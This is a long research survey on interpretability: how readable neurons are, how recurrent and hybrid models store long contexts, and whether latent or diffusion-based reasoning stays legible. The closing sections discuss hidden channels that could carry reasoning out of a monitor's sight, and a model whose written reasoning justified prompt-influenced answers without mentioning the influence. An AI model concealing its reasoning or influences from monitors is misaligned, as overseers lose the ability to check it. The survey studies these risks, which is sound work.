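They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, so the model apparently relies mostly on a few strong activations. However, even a small rise in loss may matter, as Bushnaq pointed out about autoencoders.

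Next they traced which components make a neuron fire and which use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into clusters and explains each separately. One of its example neurons has a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

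Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, though, because almost any description of a Colorado neuron will separate passages about Colorado from passages about cooking. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder.

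An accuracy of 95% would also be too low for a monitor that looks for something rare. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

In a more demanding test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers then switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with the guesses. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence for a description than a good match on existing text, because a wrong description would rarely lead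 to such a strong response.

Descriptions were most accurate for the strongest activations, which also matter most on average. But *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a small set of especially entangled neurons whose removal severely damages a model, and whose responses to negative inputs are crucial for grammar. Some of a model's most important neurons could therefore be unreadable even if 90 per cent of its neurons were readable.

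### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can have several triggers and still have only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the output "John" when its activation is negative. Someone who looked only at the triggers would see an arbitrary mixture, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

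Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to put into words what neurons add to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers.

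Facts were spread across more neurons, so researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read how the model recalls a fact, though not by finding one neuron that stores it.

The 1% figure needs careful interpretation because the lens detects only content that can be expressed in words. Dawlah and colleagues showed that it misses most of the information about who did what to whom. If a neuron adds both "doctor" and a marker for the person acting, the lens may show only "doctor". The result is therefore good evidence that neurons rarely mix two nameable concepts, but weaker evidence that their outputs have no other content.

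In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on safety tasks in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

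### Sparse by share, crowded by count

Goodfire's removal test covered one model. A group called inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). For each model, the group measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The table compares the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with totals calculated from the other two columns.

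| Model | Neurons in total | Share needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | about 37,000 | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 1.3 million | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

A smaller share of the larger model's neurons is behind each prediction, but accounting for all of them would mean reading 20 times as many neurons as in the smaller model. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3, from 31,000 to 187,000, and only 1.4-fold in Granite, where the model sizes were closer together.

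Part of the rise may come from the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9% is smaller in absolute terms. The test allows an increase of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits. A circuit for verb agreement only has to explain why the model prefers "does" to "do" while the other neurons stay at their averages. The count of 286,000 covers everything the model needs to predict any next token in ordinary text, with the other neurons set to zero. A person can read an explanation of the verb agreement circuit in an afternoon, but an explanation of all 286,000 neurons would resemble Elhage and colleagues' explanation of their one-layer model, which was complete but more than they could keep in mind.

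The share of neurons needed also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%. That figure excludes a shared expert that is always on, which they kept whole. When inneratom-ai included it, the share kept was about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

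Dividing a model into experts may also make its neurons look more selective than they are. A router sends each expert only certain tokens, so the expert's neurons have fewer kinds of input to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

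None of this tests whether the neurons have readable meanings, because a model could need 286,000 neurons and each could still have a clear label. The group plans a separate labelling study to check Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Easy text and hard text

The forum user testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a description of a neuron that works on ordinary documents may not help much, because people want to look inside models mainly to explain and predict surprising behaviour. A reader can see that a passage is about Colorado without consulting a neuron. The user proposes judging an explanation by whether people can learn more from it than from the prompt about what the model will do.

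Harder material would include random words, jailbreaks, system prompts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron labelled "Colorado" might do something else in a jailbreak that never mentions Colorado.

The labels may still hold on such text, but until someone tests them on it, this objection limits what we can conclude from the 95% and the 73%. The agents could write text that drove neurons to record-high activations, which is somewhat reassuring because it goes beyond existing documents, but they were trying to make the labels work rather than looking for cases where they fail.

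### Tests that could settle it

A labelling study would be more convincing if the researchers fixed in advance what counts as a single job for a unit and gave the labels to judges who didn't know which units were neurons. The judges could then rate neurons, autoencoder features and random directions on the same text, including passages close to a neuron's subject that don't activate it. Tigges and colleagues already compared neurons with random directions in part of their work.

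Another control is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. If agents described the neurons of a random network as successfully as those of a trained one, their descriptions would be weak evidence of what training had produced.

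Leading closed models need the same tests. Shone and Dunlap's published example comes from Llama, and the 23 models in the replication have at most 35 billion parameters. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but outsiders can't examine the neurons of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The developers of those closed models could run the tests and publish the results without releasing the weights.

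Kimi K3 is a hybrid, so if its neurons are as readable as Cammarata says, readable neurons don't require a model built only on attention. Testing whether attention affects how readable neurons are would require training a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model on the same text, with feed-forward blocks of the same size, and scoring their neurons in the same way.

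## Whether handling wider context makes a model harder to read

Developers mix recurrent layers into models mainly because attention takes a lot of compute and memory on long texts. An attention layer keeps a separate record of every token it has processed, while a recurrent layer saves memory by merging those records. If merging also makes a model harder to understand, developers may have to accept less interpretable models to handle longer texts.

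### What a long text costs

While a transformer writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is known as the key-value cache. Many models let several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. Take a transformer with 32 layers and 8 shared sets per layer, in which each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. Every token then adds

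$$32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB. (One of the twos counts the key and the value, and the other counts the bytes.) After 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the cache takes up 16 GiB.

A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters has 64 layers, each with 5,120 channels, and each channel stores 16 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, its state takes up about 10 MiB however many tokens it has read. The transformer's cache passes that size after 80 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens it is about 1,600 times as large. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar comparison for single layers. At 32,000 tokens, an attention layer of this kind needs 128 MiB, while the recurrent layer in the paper's own model needs 1.05 MiB.

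### What a fixed state gives up

A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. If two texts leave a model in the same state, it will continue both in the same way, so it can't copy both correctly. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ texts of length $n$. Copying every one of them exactly therefore requires

$$V^n \le 2^b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}.$$

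Each token from a vocabulary of 16 needs 4 bits, so a model with 32 bits of memory must fail to exactly copy some texts longer than 8 tokens, however it is trained.

For real models, though, the limit is very loose. Mamba's 10 MiB state holds about 84 million bits, enough for 5.2 million tokens at 16 bits each. The novel of 131,072 tokens would fit into 256 KiB as a plain list of token numbers, so the transformer's cache is 65,536 times as large as the text. Mamba's state has enough bits for a text of that length, so a shortage of bits doesn't explain its failures to repeat parts of one. To repeat them, Mamba has to learn to pack the text in a way that lets it find the right part again.

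In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how a simplified, one-layer Mamba stores lists of paired symbols. The model multiplies each value by its key and adds the results, much as Smolensky's tensor products bind a word to its role.

Suppose the state has two numbers. It stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0, 1), which gives (5, 10). The dot product of the state with either key returns the value stored under it. But only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, so a third key has to overlap with at least one of the others. Adding the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (6.2, 11.6). The first key now returns 6.2 instead of 5, whereas a cache would have kept the three entries separate.

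The model can tolerate small errors, because it only has to pick the right token from its vocabulary. As it stores more pairs, the errors grow. Koren and colleagues derive an approximate probability of recalling one pair out of $F$:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the width of the model's embeddings, $N$ is how many numbers each channel carries, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $N = 16$, $D = 64$ and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives an accuracy of about 97% for 16 pairs and 44% for 64. The trained models followed this curve closely. A complete Mamba layer did somewhat better, but its accuracy fell similarly. Koren and colleagues also prove that any model with a fixed state can recall the pairs reliably only if its memory is roughly proportional to their number.

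Recall depends on a model's design as well as the size of its state. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reported that it had much better recall than the first Mamba even when both states held 16 numbers per channel. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* found that amplifying one layer of a small Mamba raised its score from 84% to 92% on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. The original model apparently still had some of the missing information in its state but failed to use it.

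### Separate entries and blended ones

A transformer's cache makes the model easier to inspect because each entry belongs to a position in the text. A researcher can delete the entry for one name and see whether the answer changes, or check which attention heads used it.

From the second layer on, each cache entry mixes information about its own token with information that attention has brought in from other tokens. For example, the entry at "Curie" can encode "Marie". The cache for the novel also holds about 34 million pairs of keys and values, so a person needs some way of knowing where to look.

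Compressing what a model remembers into a blended state doesn't necessarily make it unreadable either. The state in Koren and colleagues' model looks like random numbers, but multiplying it by matrices built from the model's own weights recovered the original table of pairs. However, the model had only one layer and had learned only paired symbols. In a language model, the keys and values could be mixtures of many things, and nobody would have the right table to compare the result with.

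The hidden-attention view of Mamba can show how much each token contributed to the output. But the calculation needs the layer's inputs for every token, so the researcher has to store them, although Mamba was designed to run without doing so.

### How different models recall a pair

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that recall equally well do so in the same way. They trained small models of seven designs from scratch on a recall task. The model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a query, "C", and should answer "3". The main experiment used 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

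To find out where a model stores the link between "C" and "3", they changed the first "C" to another symbol, which makes the question unanswerable. They then restored the original activations at one position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer came back. The table gives the average probability (in per cent) of the right answer for the widest models.

| Design | Original text | Key changed | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the query (last "C") |
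|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The other two designs, H3 and BaseConv, never reached 10%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, works like the transformer on this task. It uses induction: its first layer stores "C" at the position of "3", and its second layer looks the pair up. In Mamba, restoring the value position had no effect. The model had already moved the answer to the query by the end of the first layer.

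Once Arora and colleagues examined the inside of the layer, this no longer looked like a different algorithm. Mamba's short convolution normally covers four tokens. When they cut it to one token, or removed it, Mamba could no longer learn the task. Koren and colleagues saw the same failure in their simplified model. Arora and colleagues then restored activations at the convolution's output and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task reasonably well, the convolution had carried the key to the token after the value, in this case "F". Wang and colleagues had found the same delay in a language model.

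Mamba performs a kind of induction in which the convolution forms a link and the recurrent state retrieves it. Both steps happen within one layer, so researchers who look only between layers will miss the first step.

A model's design doesn't fully determine which method it uses, either. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which the linked symbols sit at varying distances inside a nested structure, somewhat like "John had chicken and Mary had pork". Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task. Without convolutions, it still reached 93.4% at the largest width, this time with a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's. These tasks don't show how larger models handle ordinary prose.

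### Hybrids on long texts

Hybrids keep some attention layers so that they can still look up details from earlier in the text. According to its download page, Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. It accepts 262,144 tokens without adjustment. Based on the listed dimensions, at 2 bytes per number, the eight attention layers would need 8 GiB of memory to store a context of that length, while the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, would need only about 24 MiB.

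Nearly all the model's memory of a long text is therefore still a cache with an entry for each token. The cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every layer used attention. Researchers can inspect its entries as they would in a transformer, but an explanation that covers only the attention layers leaves out three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens.

DeltaNet layers blend information in a slightly more orderly way than the simplified Mamba, because the delta rule lets them erase what the state holds under a key before writing a new value there. For example, storing 7 under the key (1, 0) in a state of (5, 10) gives (12, 10) with plain addition, but (7, 10) if the layer fully erases the old value first. Erasing helps when a text changes a variable's value, but overlapping keys still interfere with each other.

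Qwen3.5-9B scores 63.0 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scores 50.7. The two models differ in training as well as layers, so these scores are weak evidence about architecture. For a closer comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to match Olmo 3, a transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of 4,096 recent tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tests, with two methods of extending the models to longer texts.

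| Model and extension method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The main reported gain at 64,000 tokens is 14.1 points, but it falls to 6 when both models use the same extension method. The comparison is good evidence that recurrent layers work better with full attention than short-window layers do. It doesn't show that this combination works as well as using full attention in every layer.

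*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that an earlier hybrid from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, matched full attention on standard tests, including one for long texts, but fell behind at a larger scale on questions that require several linked steps. The company therefore gave M2, which has 230 billion parameters, full attention in all 62 layers. The report gives no scores for this failure, but its tables do cover hybrids with attention windows. On a word-counting test, one of these matched full attention at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it scored 72 and full attention scored 90. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, the company's next series returned to attention that needs less computation.

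*Anchor* (2026) reports a similar weakness in longer contexts. Its hybrid, converted from Llama-3-8B, has full attention in a quarter of its layers. The hybrid beat the original model on RULER by 6 points at 4,000 tokens and 6.8 at 8,000. By 16,000 tokens, the hybrid's score had dropped 15.4 points and the original's 6.6, which would put the hybrid slightly behind.

In one case, the attention layers helped researchers explain how a hybrid model finds distant text. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) compares a model that attends to summaries of earlier text with a hybrid that also has some full-attention layers. Attention maps for one hidden sentence suggest that the full-attention layers join information from distant parts of the text. The report presents this as a hypothesis, which one example without an ablation can't confirm.

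Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. If trained hybrids use this ability, researchers will have to trace information back and forth between the cache and the recurrent state, because studying each part separately would not show how the model solves the problem.

### Reaching a fact and knowing that it matters

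Even with a complete cache, a model has to give the relevant tokens enough weight, and wider context makes this harder. In the earlier example of closing a quotation mark, a token with a score of 4 had a weight of 0.86 alongside nine others with a score of 0. Alongside 131,071 such tokens, its weight would fall to 0.0004, and it would need a score of about 13.6 to get back to 0.86.

Philosophers call a much broader version of this difficulty the frame problem. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, traces it to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who in 1969 were trying to describe a changing world in logic. Painting a box red changes its colour but not its position, and a logical system needs a compact way to represent everything that stays the same.

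Daniel Dennett turned this into a problem about relevance. In his thought experiment, a robot has to rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. One version of the robot works through the consequences of pulling out the wagon that holds the battery, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that this won't change the colour of the walls.

Fodor thought the problem was more fundamental, because any belief may bear on any other. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Any sensible person ignores this, but logic alone gives no reason to treat it as less important than whether the milk is cold.

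Attention fits one half of Fodor's point, since any earlier token can in principle affect the current one. It also allows a model to select relevant information when it is needed instead of when it is first read. Suppose a long report mentions in passing that the caretaker is left-handed, and a question 100,000 tokens later depends on this. An attention layer still has the entry for that remark and can match it to the question. In a recurrent layer, how much of the remark is kept is determined before the question is processed.

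But attention doesn't solve the frame problem. Attention scores are learned in training and may be wrong, and a fact may become relevant only in light of another. Most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights rather than its input text, so that knowledge has no cache entries. Someone interpreting the model can't learn from a list of the passages it used why it didn't use the others.

### How context changes a word

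Context also affects what the stored entries mean. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks which theory of meaning a transformer would embody if its vectors represented the meanings of words. Grindrod doesn't defend this controversial assumption at length, but suggests that transformers could still serve as a scientific model of interpretation without it.

The philosophical dispute is about sentences such as "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. The sentence seems true when said to a photographer who wants something green, and false when said to a botanist who is identifying the species. Contextualists conclude that what any word contributes depends on the occasion. Radical contextualists add that a word's standing meaning isn't the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says. Semantic minimalists reply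 that each sentence has a literal meaning of its own, whatever else people use it to convey.

Grindrod places the transformer between these positions. Each token starts with the same embedding every time, which resembles a standing meaning. Attention then changes it practically every time, whether or not anything in the word calls for a change. The result is a vector of the same kind as the original, so the standing meaning is already in the right format, contrary to what radical contextualists would expect. The transformer has no obvious counterpart to the minimalist's fixed sentence meaning, because the vectors for "Birds fly" change when another sentence comes before it.

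The theory also treats unrelated meanings of a word the same way as related ones. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of the starting vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". Attention has to move this one vector towards geology or music.

Having the same format is weak evidence, since engineers give every vector in the residual stream the same number of dimensions. Grindrod's better evidence is that the starting vectors have sensible neighbours, and that one team replaced them with vectors from an older word model without making a transformer less accurate at classifying documents. Much of the theory would also apply to Mamba, which doesn't use attention but still starts with fixed embeddings and changes them according to context.

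Most language models, unlike BERT, read only from left to right, which causes another difficulty. In "The bank was muddy", such a model computes its vectors for "bank" before it reaches "muddy", and it can't go back to change them. The evidence that this is a river bank can only appear in later vectors. An interpreter therefore can't rely on the entry at "bank" to find out what the word means in the sentence, even if the cache is complete.

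### Ten facts about a city

Oka tried to test how 13 models handle the frame problem, counting a compressed version of one model separately. The prompt lists ten facts about a city, including a building that might collapse, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. The model has to identify which facts affect a walk to the library, suggest a route, and then account for a closed path and a further trip by train. Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o scored the answers out of 60.

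Of the models tested, all of which are now old, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models scored 28, and several scored close to zero.

The better models could sort a short list sensibly and revise a plan, but this is limited evidence about the frame problem because Oka had already chosen the ten facts and told the models that some might not matter. The hard part for Dennett's robot was finding the few relevant facts among everything it knew without checking every one. The prompt also gives no map, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. GPT-4o scored its own answers as well as the other models' answers, and no human checked the scores. Oka acknowledges that the scoring needs validation and that a single scenario isn't a realistic task.

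A harder test would hide the relevant facts in a long text and make each fact relevant only because of another. One page might state that the library has moved into the old station, and a much later page that the old station is closed on Mondays. Removing either page would change the right answer to whether the library is open on Mondays, and a program could check the answer.

### Testing for a conflict

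Researchers could use the same kind of text to test whether handling wider context makes a model harder to read. They would train a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent model on the same data, and choose versions that answer questions about long texts equally well. Otherwise a recurrent model might look easy to explain only because it had retained little of the text.

Investigators would then get each model's cache or state, but not the text or the questions. They would write down which facts the model had kept and predict which questions it would answer correctly. They could also predict which passages would change an answer if deleted. They would repeat this at 4,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. If the predictions got worse at the same rate for all three models, the cause would be the length of the text, but if they got worse mainly for the recurrent model, it would be the merging of that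 model's records.

The recall experiments used inputs much shorter than these. Koren and colleagues tested up to about 4,000 tokens, and Arora and colleagues' main task had 32 pairs.

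## Whether reasoning in hidden states can still be followed

A recurrent layer's state stores information from the text a model has processed. In latent reasoning, hidden vectors also store the model's intermediate results, which have no original text to compare them with. How much of the reasoning a reader can still follow depends on whether anyone can translate the vectors into words and on how much text the model still produces alongside them.

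### Feeding the last vector back in

When an ordinary transformer finishes a pass, it uses its final vector to choose a token and then discards the vector. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, skips the token and feeds the vector into the first layer as the next input. A token can carry about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536. The model can therefore pass on a half-finished calculation without putting it into a word, so those steps produce no text for a reader to follow.

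Such vectors can sometimes be read. Engels and colleagues cite studies of CODI, a similar model that learned to compress a written chain of thought into vectors. Researchers read its intermediate steps with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a hidden vector to see which tokens the vector makes most likely. Changing the vectors also changed the model's behaviour as expected. But CODI's vectors replaced written reasoning, so they may be easier to translate into words than vectors a model develops by itself.

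A full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written token and sends the vector along with it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, compute the input for the next pass as

$$u_t = (W_H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W_G e_t).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the final vector of the previous pass, and $e_t$ is the embedding of the token just written. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore only controls how much of each hidden number is kept. For example, if the first part is (4, −2) and the token's part is (0.9, 0.5), the next input is (3.6, −1).

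With a billion parameters, these models matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation per token. They also often reasoned in fewer words. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar model that passes a vector from one of the upper layers to the next token.

Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback doesn't make the whole computation deeper. With 60 layers and 1,000 written tokens, the longest path is up to 60,000 layers with or without it. But in the full-bandwidth design, that whole path can bypass the written tokens. For that reason, Sheffield and colleagues single out scaled-up versions of this design as especially concerning.

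The trained models may hardly use such long paths. To train them efficiently, the team runs a whole text through the model several times, each time feeding in the previous run's vectors shifted by one position. After three runs, the feedback can have carried information across two tokens. Further runs changed neither the hidden states nor the prediction error, so longer chains of feedback seem to make little difference on ordinary text. The team doesn't know why the vectors settle so quickly, and harder problems might lead a model to use longer chains.

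### What DiffusionGemma passes between steps

Engels and colleagues' June 2026 study of DiffusionGemma examines a hidden channel in a working model in much more detail. At each step, the model scores every vocabulary token at every position in its 256-token canvas. It then divides the scores by a temperature and samples a token at each position. The temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, which increasingly concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

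The model then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and keeps tokens starting with the most certain. It keeps as many as it can while the entropies of the kept tokens, excluding the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.3 and 0.9, it would keep the first three tokens, because their sum without the 0.3 is 0.05. Keeping the fourth would bring the sum to 0.35, so the model replaces that token with a random one.

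The next step receives this canvas and a vector for each position,

$$s = \text{softmax}(\ell/\tau)\,W_E,$$

where $\ell$ is the list of scores, $\tau$ the temperature and $W_E$ the embedding table. The vector is therefore a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether the information passed between its steps counts as readable. If it doesn't, a hidden chain of reasoning can run through all 48 steps, and the upper bound on the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the matching Gemma 4 model. If it does, only a single step is opaque, and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so in practice the ratio of 28.6 would be about 7 to 10.

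To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues limited how much information the vectors could carry. In one version they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability above 3%. They spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens, which erased any information there. Under either limit, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks.

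A short list of tokens could still work as a private code, so the team compared the tokens with the final text of the model's responses to 800 user prompts. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens, even at the earliest steps, matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten places of it. This standard is generous because a word such as "the" will often match something nearby by chance.

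Under the top-eight rule, many tokens fitted no category, especially at late steps. By then the model may give one token 99% probability, leaving the other seven to share less than 1%. Engels and colleagues think these low-probability tokens may be noise but can't rule out that they convey hidden reasoning. The 3% test is somewhat reassuring, because the model did as well on the benchmarks without them.

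The ratio of 1.1 also depends on counting blends of tokens as readable. Under Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule, DiffusionGemma's ratio would presumably stay closer to 28.6.

### Answers before reasons

Reading each draft doesn't show how the model got from one draft to the next. Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer first and explain afterwards. An ordinary transformer would have to commit to a number before writing any of the explanation. DiffusionGemma's leading answer after a few steps was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the explanation further along the canvas, and then it changed the answer to 8. (Nine would be right if one counted 400 itself.)

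Earlier still, the model had not settled on a one-digit or a two-digit answer. A second digit shifts every later token by one place, so the draft mixed two versions of the same text. The team found such mixtures only where the model was working out spacing, and found no convincing case of it choosing between two texts with different meanings.

The model also tends to determine the length of a reply before its content. When it was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, after one step it assigned a probability near 1 to blanks at every position beyond 55, and the finished reply had 50 tokens. When it writes code, it often generates the main loop before the variables the loop uses, although the variables come first in the finished program.

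In one case, the final text leaves out a step that the model needed. Researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence like Fibonacci's, with the word "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would have to be displayed without its 3, even though the next number, 21, is the sum of 8 and 13. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to compute the later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". Only someone who had saved the drafts could follow this.

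These are individual examples, and Engels and colleagues don't know how often such things happen. In the monitorability tests, a second model tries to infer from the text how the first model reached its answer. DiffusionGemma's results were similar to Gemma 4's, even though its chains of thought were shorter, which usually makes them harder to monitor. But its answers ran over many canvases, which it writes in order, like an ordinary transformer writing very long tokens. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about reasoning that fits inside a single canvas.

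Engels and colleagues warn against extending their results to other latent-reasoning models. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which pushes them towards being readable, and Coconut has no such step. They also expect that larger canvases, or a lot of training that rewards only correct final answers, could make the intermediate states harder to read. A monitor that reads every draft would also need much more compute than one that reads only the result.

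### The dispute over Astra

Hidden reasoning became a public controversy in September 2026, after The Information reported on OpenAI's commercial model Astra in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the next day, the article compared Astra to a looped transformer that Geiping and colleagues had described a year earlier, and mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

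OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on X a few hours later. The statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's comes from his answer, which the forum post quotes at length. He complains of "confused reporting", but in the quoted text he neither confirms nor denies that Astra reuses its layers. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report.

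Kahn (2026) collected experts' reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

Reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a written chain of thought, as Raschka explains. Kahn also writes that a looped model produces no readable text except its final answer, but this can't be true of Astra, because OpenAI published a long analysis of its written reasoning the same day. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

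A more serious worry is that the number of loops may be adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, noted that Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI could easily increase Astra's depth later. It is unclear whether doing so would be worthwhile. The forum post includes an AI-written survey of published looped models, in which the largest models loop the least. A model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops in training, while one with 20 billion used two.

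### Shorter reasoning, and more done without it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements relevant to this dispute, which had previously relied mostly on guesses. In its main tests, a second model reads Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question such as whether a hint influenced the result. The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches times the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

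Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Where it wrote more, the gap mostly closed, except on two sets of tasks in which a change in the prompt altered Astra's answers and its reasoning justified them without mentioning the change. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those that saw everything did worse overall.

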